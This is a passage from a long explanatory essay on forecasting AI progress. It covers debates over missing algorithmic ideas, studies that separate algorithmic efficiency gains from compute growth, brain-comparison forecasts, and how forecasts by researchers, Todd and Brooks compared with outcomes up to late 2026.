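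The cause of the slowdown is less clear. Easy discoveries may have run out. Some algorithms had also reached a proven limit and couldn't be improved further, and researchers may have turned to approximate methods, which the study excludes. Only the first explanation would be a bad sign for AI. Machine learning is largely a collection of approximate methods, and some researchers who left exact algorithms may have moved to it. Still, computer science had far more researchers in the 2000s than in the 1970s, so a growing field doesn't automatically keep up its rate of discovery.

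The study is stronger evidence against treating ideas as equal units, because a count of discoveries would miss how widely the rate of improvement varied. Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, mostly because someone replaced an exponential method with a much faster kind. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm, but some of those improvements were enormous. The rate also depended on the size of the problem. On problems with a thousand items, 18% of families improved faster than computer hardware, compared with 43% on problems with a billion.

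### How many ideas are still missing

The insight model's forecast depends mainly on a guess about how much remains to be found. Tsvi and Abram, two researchers concerned about the dangers of AI, argued over that guess on the forum LessWrong in 2025. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi challenged Abram's estimate of a roughly 50% chance of a self-improving general AI by about 2030. Tsvi put the chance at around 1% or less.

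They were discussing a system that could do more than a capable chatbot. In an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that affects the world as much as humanity does and in the same way, by figuring out how to figure things out and then using the results to build powerful things.

Tsvi's argument has five steps:

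1. General intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer doesn't contain these ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them.
4. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how far away AGI is.
5. Such an uncertain forecast should be spread over a long period, which leaves little probability for the next five years.

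Abram accepted that some ideas were missing. He estimated that scale alone had at most a 10% chance of being enough, even if developers increased training compute more than five-hundredfold by 2030. But he objected that bridges become much more likely once engineers are trying to build them. He also thought that being able to talk to a computer like a person was strong evidence that many of the ideas were already in place. Tsvi replied that people had expected fluent conversation to require general intelligence, and that language models had shown it requires less. Fluency is therefore weaker evidence than it would have seemed in 2015.

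Their main disagreement was about how big the missing ideas were. Tsvi meant ideas that most researchers never have and a great researcher has a few times in a lifetime. He compared extrapolating from language models to noticing that carriages had gone from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but through other inventions. Abram meant changes such as the chat training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and the reasoning training behind o1 in 2024. These had arrived roughly every two years, which left time for one or two more before 2030, unless AI sped up the research. When he spelled this out, he lowered his estimate from 50% to about 30%.

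Abram also pointed to the time it takes to try an idea. A professor's plan for a new kind of system might take several generations of students thirty years to build, and AI that programs well could cut this to weeks. The history of AI partly supports him, since backpropagation and convolutional networks were both published decades before anyone could use them at scale, but it doesn't show that the ideas Tsvi has in mind have been published too.

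Tsvi did make some testable predictions. He thought that over the next few years language models probably wouldn't invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match their 2025 performance with 1/300 of the training data. AI systems have since proved theorems of undisputed importance, so the prediction about science already looks wrong, at least for mathematics. It is harder to judge so soon whether mathematicians will adopt many concepts that AI invented. The proofs don't test the prediction about data, because a system can do original mathematics and still need far more text than any person could read.

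In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander assumed for the sake of argument that AGI needs another idea as big as the transformer, and estimated how long that would take. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted nine years has an even chance of lasting at least nine more. The transformer was nine years old, so the rule gives a 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, chance of an equally large advance within three years.

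This is the formula of the simplified reconstruction, with *a* set to 1 and 74 replaced by 9, so the reconstruction's 3% by 2030 and Alexander's 25% within three years come from the same mathematics. The Median Group asked when researchers would have every idea they need and expected a great many to be missing, while Alexander asked about a single idea and counted time from the last one of similar size.

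Alexander's answer depends heavily on that choice. If the missing idea is only as big as the reasoning methods of 2024, the wait is counted from two years ago, and the chance of finding the idea reaches 25% in eight months. If AGI needs two transformer-sized ideas, one after the other, each with a median wait of nine years, the chance of having both is about 4% within three years and 18% within nine. Alexander's list of landmarks jumps from 1967 to 2010, leaving out backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTMs, which shows how easily a list-maker can create or remove a long gap.

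Alexander expects the growing number of researchers to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and thinks AI's own contributions will speed up progress further. The slowdown in exact algorithms is a reason to doubt that more researchers will be enough. His argument about delays is more convincing. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, but today's laboratories already have the computers, so they could try a new idea at full scale almost immediately.

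He also expects laboratories to keep scaling language models for as long as it works. If it stops working, he thinks they will spend a few months testing existing alternatives and then continue from where they left off. A few months would be enough only if the right alternative is already among them, and Tsvi's central argument is that it probably isn't.

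## Better methods or more compute: measurements from 2013 to 2026

Tsvi, Abram and Alexander all asked how long the next big idea would take. Richard Sutton, who named temporal-difference learning, thinks AI researchers overrate their own ideas and underrate the falling price of computing. Since 2013, several groups have tried to measure how much new ideas and cheaper computing each contribute to progress. Recent experiments suggest that the two are harder to separate than most of these groups assumed.

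### The bitter lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) draws its evidence from computer chess, computer Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers began by building human knowledge into their programs, such as chess strategy or the way the vocal tract forms sounds. This helped at first, and researchers found it satisfying, but progress then levelled off. The breakthroughs came from general methods that could use as much computing power as was available. Deep Blue relied on search, AlphaGo on search and learning, and the best speech and vision programs on learning from large amounts of data.

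Sutton attributes this to the length of a research project. Over two or three years, computers improve only moderately, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to get better results. Over a longer period, computing becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use the additional computation overtake those that can't.

Within a week of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the successful vision networks were full of human design. A convolutional network doesn't have to learn that a cat is still a cat after it moves to the left, because its designers gave each filter the same weights everywhere in the image. Attention is also a human design. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution, so the dispute is over how much such design choices are worth compared with more compute, and his essay has no numbers that could settle it. Sutton also chose his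 four fields knowing how they had turned out, and they don't include tabular data, where neural networks trailed decision trees for a decade.

Sutton is unsure whether language models confirm the lesson, though many people consider them the best evidence for it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that these models use enormous amounts of computing but also build in human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo trained on human games.

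### Estimates from 2013 to 2024

Grace's 2013 study was one of the first broad comparisons. It covered six domains, from chess and Go to factoring large numbers, and found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware.

Later researchers measured how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had fallen. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained image networks from different years until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the operations each required. The best network of 2019 needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cheaper hardware alone would have cut the cost only about elevenfold over the same period. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results and estimated that the requirement halved every nine months,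 though their data were consistent with anything from four to 25 months.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and co-authors, gives the best-known figure for language models. They compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, making training about 22,000 times as efficient over the period. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time. Over ten years, halving every 14.3 months would give a gain of about 340 times, while halving every 4.5 months would give about 100 million times.

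The central figure may also be too high. The study fitted a formula to models built by others, and the developers with the best methods tended to have the most compute, so the fit can easily attribute to methods some of the gains that came from compute. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold.

Over those years, training compute grew by about seven powers of ten and efficiency by a little over four. Multiplying the two gives what forecasters call effective compute, the amount of computing the old methods would have needed for the same results. On a logarithmic scale, better methods supplied nearly two-fifths of its growth and bigger training runs the rest. Genewein and colleagues break down the growth of the runs into a yearly increase of about 1.5 times in the computing a dollar buys and about 2.5 times in spending. Multiplied together,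 these give growth of 3.75 times a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth of the largest runs over the past decade. Most of the increase in compute therefore came from bigger budgets, which can't keep growing at that rate forever.

### Looking for the 22,000

The 2024 estimate is a total that doesn't show which inventions contributed to it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by experiment. They replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

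| Modern component | Alternative | Gain from the modern one |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block | Normalising them after each block | 1.87 times |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 times |
| Rotary position signals | The 2017 transformer's position signals | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 times |
| Cosine schedule for the step size | Other common schedules | less than 1.05 times |

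The gains are small, and multiplying them together overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once to get something close to the 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate results predicted that efficiency would fall by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by a factor of 1.33. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplication predicted a 21.7-fold gain, and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse there than in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much better the modern engine is.

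The researchers couldn't test everything at this size, so they took some estimates from other people's work. These were a gain of about 2 times from dividing a network into experts, at most 3 times from better training data, and about 1.6 times from better ways of cutting text into tokens. The total is then 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 290.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the amount of compute. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted each family's best results to a scaling law:

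loss = 1.9 + constant / compute<sup>α</sup>

Here 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM therefore changed how fast the loss falls much more than the small changes since 2017, which barely affected it. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to get within 3.4 of this minimum, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5.

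The second large gain came from the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas rather than by training models. Their equation gives a factor of only about 1.2 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, near the scale where the earlier advice on that balance came from, but about 3.4 at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

They then extended all these results to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023.

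| Change | Gain at the compute of 2023 | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. On that scale, two changes account for 88% of the progress that the study could reconstruct. The total for 2012 to 2023 is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data and changes that nobody tested could explain the gap.

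### How far the lines stretch

These totals depend on a long extrapolation. By the usual formula, the largest transformer in the scaling runs took about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the fitted lines by a factor of about 65,000. Over that range, a small error in a slope produces a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper had put it at 6,930, about twice the current figure.

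The comparison is weakest for the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better tuning might narrow the gap. The study's LSTMs also had only one layer, although two-layer versions did worse at every size tried.

The conclusion that two changes dominate is more robust than the total, because it held in all of these variations. The difference between the LSTM's slope and the other two is also large enough to see in the measured range, where the transformer's advantage more than tripled as the target got harder. A plausible reason is that LSTMs make poor use of distant words, as Kaplan and colleagues found.

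### Why the gain grows

A slight difference between two exponents is enough to produce gains of this size. Suppose one method's loss falls as *C*<sup>−0.05</sup>, where *C* is compute, and a newer method's falls as *C*<sup>−0.06</sup>, with the same constant in front and no irreducible part. To match the newer method running on compute *C*, the older one needs an amount *X* such that

*X*<sup>−0.05</sup> = *C*<sup>−0.06</sup>, so *X* = *C*<sup>1.2</sup>

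The compute-equivalent gain is *X* / *C* = *C*<sup>0.2</sup>. The table measures compute in units of the amount at which the two methods tie.

| Compute of the newer method | Loss | Compute the older method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 1 million | 10 |
| 10 billion | 0.25 | 1 trillion | 100 |

The gain grows tenfold for every 100,000-fold rise in the newer method's compute. Gundlach and colleagues report gains against the older method's compute, and a 100,000-fold rise in that multiplies the gain by about 6.8. A developer who tried both methods at the smallest size would see no difference and might reasonably discard the newer one.

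The table includes no new inventions from one row to the next. But if training runs grow fourfold a year, the measured gain of each year's best model over the older method will grow by 32% each year, and people may attribute that growth to a series of new ideas. This effect could account for much of the steady algorithmic progress reported in earlier studies.

The measured rate of progress in efficiency depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained on more compute than the last. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers.

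These measurements also help quantify the argument between Sutton and Brooks. An LSTM is a general learning method that improves with compute, as the bitter lesson recommends, yet at the scale of 2023 it would have needed several hundred times as much compute to match a transformer. Design mattered a great deal, but mainly because it determined how much each additional unit of compute improved performance.

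### Many small changes, or better data

The LSTM experiments conflict with Genewein and colleagues' brief claim that efficiency improved largely through many small changes, for which they cite a 2023 paper by Ding and colleagues. For loss on text up to 2023, the experiments are better evidence, particularly because the small changes together helped less than their separate gains implied.

Small changes may still matter in ways this method of counting misses. Some make training more stable, so a very large run finishes instead of failing halfway. Others, such as FlashAttention, make the same operations run faster on a chip. Neither kind lowers the number of operations much, but developers might not have been able to build today's largest models without them.

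It is also uncertain which changes belong in the small category. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies in which the gain from dividing a network into experts keeps growing with compute. The gain is 7 times at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in one study and 20 times at only 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in the other, while Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2 times. If either study is right, even more of the progress depends on scale.

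Training data could account for much of the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The target stayed the same, so methods that help only at ever larger scales can't explain much of the drop. Faster chips may explain some of it if the hardware wasn't held constant.

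A more direct test, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, appeared in September 2026. Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague, Han, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, with datasets from the same years. The datasets ranged from about 9 billion tokens of web pages popular on Reddit to collections from across the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model. Most of the gain came from the data. Patel and Han say it would be naive to conclude that the work on models was therefore much less important. Their starting point helps explain the result, because GPT-2 was already a transformer and the largest gain in the other study had happened before their comparison began.

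### Compute at the frontier

Another way to separate the effects of better methods and more compute is to compare finished models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, depended on training compute, release date and developer. Neil Thompson also worked on the study of LSTMs and transformers, so the two studies are not fully independent.

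With date and developer held constant, ten times the compute raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2.2, enough to raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%. Progress shared by the whole field between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as 7.5 times as much compute. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small ones, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40.

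Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute, largely because the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5.

That factor looks too high. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which implies about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Five thousand times as much would be roughly eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in July 2026, more than a year after GPT-4.5 came out. An overestimate would also help explain why GPT-4.5 appears unusually inefficient in the study. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute grew at most about 600-fold. It would still count for around three times as much as shared progress on a logarithmic scale, so the main finding would hold, but by a smaller margin.

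Away from the frontier, methods mattered much more. The smallest model from a major developer to reach a modest fixed score needed a fiftieth as much compute as the first to do so. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction.

### Why the yearly rates disagree

One of the higher recent estimates comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Single benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so they combined 38 of them, with results for 179 models, into one scale. A model's position on it is its capability, which they describe by

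capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the methods and *k* for how much extra compute helps. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same rise through compute alone would take *e*<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six times as much, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate by Ho that is higher still, at tenfold a year.

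Because *k* is in the exponent, small changes in it have large effects. The second Llama generation alone gives a rate of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50. They also assume that the gain from better methods is the same at every level of compute, though they say it might not be and that they lacked the data to check.

The next table converts the main estimates to yearly rates.

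| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | 2.5 times |
| The 2024 study of 231 language models | Loss on text | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP | Loss on text | about 1.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the growing compute of notable models | Loss on text | 2.1 times |
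| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | MMLU-Pro score | about 3.4 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6 times |

Most of these differences are to be expected, because the estimates measure different things. Loss on text reflects only how well a model predicts the next token. Benchmark scores also rise when developers train a model to follow instructions or to reason, and by one estimate the move to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A rate based on benchmarks since 2023 should therefore be higher than one based on loss up to 2023. The two rows for Gundlach and colleagues come from the same experiments and differ only in the amount of compute.

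For a similar reason, compute can account for 80 to 90% of the gains at the frontier even though the compute needed for a fixed score fell fiftyfold. The best models grew so much larger that most of their gains came from size, while matching an older level of performance took far less compute than before. In chess engines, the share of credit due to software also depends on the level of play.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for gains that could come mostly from better data.

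### If compute stops growing

In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected growth in compute to slow around 2029, because of limits on investment or on chip factories. It estimated that AI chips already took up perhaps 15% of factory capacity. Even if they took all of it, that would allow fewer than three more doublings before further growth required new factories. It expected AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after compute did.

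How much progress would slow depends on which account of efficiency is right. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from spending and 3 times from algorithms to get about 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. On their figures, if training runs stopped growing, better algorithms would still triple effective compute each year, a 243-fold increase over five years.

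That calculation assumes that the 3 doesn't depend on growing compute. Using an earlier version of the LSTM study, Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew. If compute had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, or grown about 25-fold in five years. Even this slower rate probably overstates future gains, since nearly all of it came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which developers can't do again.

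The most pessimistic figure comes from counting only the gains that don't depend on scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts these at a factor of 2.6 between 2012 and 2023, or 9% a year. At that rate, the gain over five years would be a factor of only 1.5. This is too low as a forecast because it leaves out better data, reasoning training and everything else outside the experiments. Reasoning training may depend on scale too, since a model has to solve some problems by itself before it can learn from rewards, but nobody has measured this properly.

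Forethought adds that the past could also make the prospects look worse than they are. If each level of compute has its own useful methods, researchers whose compute stopped growing at a much higher level than today's might find many that make no difference now. For the same reason, a legal cap on the size of training runs would slow progress more than earlier estimates implied. A ban on algorithm research would achieve less if compute kept growing, because methods that depend on scale become easier to notice as their advantage increases.

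If the largest training runs stopped growing but total compute did not, laboratories could still test more ideas each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

AI systems that do research might make up for some of the missing compute. For progress to accelerate by itself, without more people or machines, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, according to a model by Cunningham and colleagues. They roughly estimate the gain per point at 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been increasing. Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations but warns that this is not a probability because the inputs are so poor. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly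 would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates also disagree most about this rate.

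## Forecasts and outcomes, 1988 to December 2026

Doubt about the rate of efficiency progress also affects an older kind of forecast, in which forecasters estimate how much computation the human brain does and predict when machines will match it. They wanted a numerical target, whereas Simon and Newell had earlier based their predictions on what their own programs could do.

### Comparing machines with the brain

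The robotics researcher Hans Moravec used this method in *Mind Children* (1988) and updated it in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). The later version has four steps:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer could do the retina's job with about 10<sup>9</sup> instructions a second.
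2. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.
3. The falling price of computing shows when a machine that fast will be affordable.
4. Programs with humanlike abilities will follow soon after the hardware.

In 1988 Moravec had estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>13</sup> calculations a second. He expected a $10 million machine to match it before 2010 and a $1,000 machine by 2030. He raised the estimate tenfold in the 1998 paper and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. In his 1999 book *Robot*, he moved the date for robots as intelligent as people to about 2040.

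The hardware arrived on time. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine for about $5 million that did 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, and in 2022 a $1,600 graphics card came close to 10<sup>14</sup>. But no computer of 2010 had humanlike abilities, so the fourth step failed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists Moravec's 2010 date as falsified. It includes only forecasts that failed or are still open, so it can't show how often forecasters are right or too cautious.

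In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020 and a machine to pass for a person in conversation by 2029. The price forecast was too optimistic by a factor of several hundred, since a $700 graphics card of 2020 did about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> ordinary operations a second. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, drew on Kurzweil's argument about exponential growth. In 2009 he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean of his distribution.

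Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, improved Moravec's method in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Instead of asking how fast a computer must run, she asked how much compute it would take to train a model that could transform the economy, and what that would cost. She put the brain at about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a model that learned as efficiently as a person would need about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Repeating the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history would take about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Her other estimates lay between these and mostly concerned how much data a neural network of roughly brain size would need. She weighted the estimates, giving 5% to the lifetime figure and 10% to evolution, and projected when someone could afford each one, which gave a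 median date of about 2050.

A simplified version shows how the dates arise. Suppose the largest training run of 2020 used 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, spending doubles every two years, and the price of computing halves every two and a half years. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. The 2024 study of 231 language models estimated that it halved every 8.4 months.

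| Compute needed with the methods of 2020 | Year reached if algorithms halve it every 2.5 years | Year reached if they halve it every 8.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (a human lifetime) | 2020 | 2020 |
| 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP | 2043 | 2033 |
| 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP (evolution) | 2063 | 2044 |

The method's main attraction is that a tenfold error about the brain's computation moves these dates by less than three years, because growth is so fast. Its weakest assumption is that the brain's computation is evidence of how much training a machine needs. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use calculations so differently that one figure is no guide to the other. The lowest estimate has already failed, since Grok 4 used about 500 times the lifetime figure and has not transformed the economy. That doesn't refute the higher estimates, but the biology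 gives no reason to prefer one of them over another. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

### Asking researchers for dates

Surveys rely on expert judgement rather than comparisons with the brain. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences estimated when AI would reach various milestones. The last row of the table comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, cited in Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

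| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Playing poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | 2019, when Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker |
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot did so by then |
| Writing simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | 2021, OpenAI's Codex |
| Writing a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023, GPT-4 |
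| Equalling the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025, when DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a paper where the best student got 90 |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | September 2026, an OpenAI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem |

Matching some forecasts to outcomes requires judgement. Pluribus, for example, never entered the World Series of Poker. Even so, researchers were off by a few years on poker, programming and essays, and by 25 years or more on mathematics. They were too optimistic about laundry, which requires handling physical objects.

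The surveys are least reliable for distant dates. In 2016 the median forecast for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace and colleagues asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the median was about 2138. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. In 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, the median for the first question was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

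### Todd's score for 18 months of forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In October 2026 he compared his and other people's forecasts with what had happened.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
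| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
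| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters, who have the best records of forecasting world politics, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90% as fast as it described.

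Todd had been more bullish than most but still greatly underestimated progress. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, and he put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He gives two reasons for his errors. First, after progress sped up in 2024, he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he assumed that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, so predicting a gain of only two points from 10% means predicting a sharp slowdown.

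These results don't prove that forecasters are always too cautious. Most of the misses come from one surprise, the faster trend after 2024, so they are not independent. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and several concern mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. Revenue is useful evidence because customers' spending doesn't depend on a test. Todd's revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. He was right to expect little effect on total employment or economic output.

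### Brooks's predictions

Rodney Brooks, who argued with Sutton about the bitter lesson, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them regularly since. Many predict that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date, which suits a sceptic because the forecast is wrong if it happens sooner.

Brooks's best forecasts are about machines that move. When several carmakers were promising driverless cars by about 2020, he correctly said that they would take much longer, but he may have overcorrected. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks stresses that remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, which affects the cost of the service but hardly explains the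 eight-year gap between his forecast and the launch.

His predictions about deep learning were less accurate. He predicted that by 2020 newspapers would be reporting the end of the deep-learning era, and that researchers would agree on the "next big thing" beyond it between 2023 and 2027. He later counted language models as that next thing. The date fits, but these models are built on transformers, which are deep networks trained by backpropagation, so they extended the deep-learning era.

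In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, an essay of November 2026, Brooks argues that neural networks and reinforcement learning may stop being the best answer to new problems, as steam did around 1900. Steam pumped water out of mines from 1712 and went on to drive factories, power ocean crossings by about 1838 and generate electricity from 1884, but it was no use for aeroplanes. Because new technologies take decades to become practical, Brooks says, researchers should already be working on successors.

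The advice is sound, and the long waits for backpropagation and convolutional networks support it. But Brooks says nobody knows when current methods will reach their limit, so the essay can't be scored the way his 2018 list can. Steam also had nearly two centuries of success before it reached its limit. The records of Brooks and Todd conflict less than they seem to, because Brooks was mostly right about slow progress in the physical world, while Todd wasn't optimistic enough about software.

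### The pace in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of Ho and colleagues' scale, combines results from about 40 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2, released by Anthropic on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) call this result "just one data point" in *The Epoch Brief*. A line starting at the 136.6 points scored by OpenAI's o1-mini and rising by 14 a year would have reached about 167 by Fable's release, so Fable was about half a year ahead.

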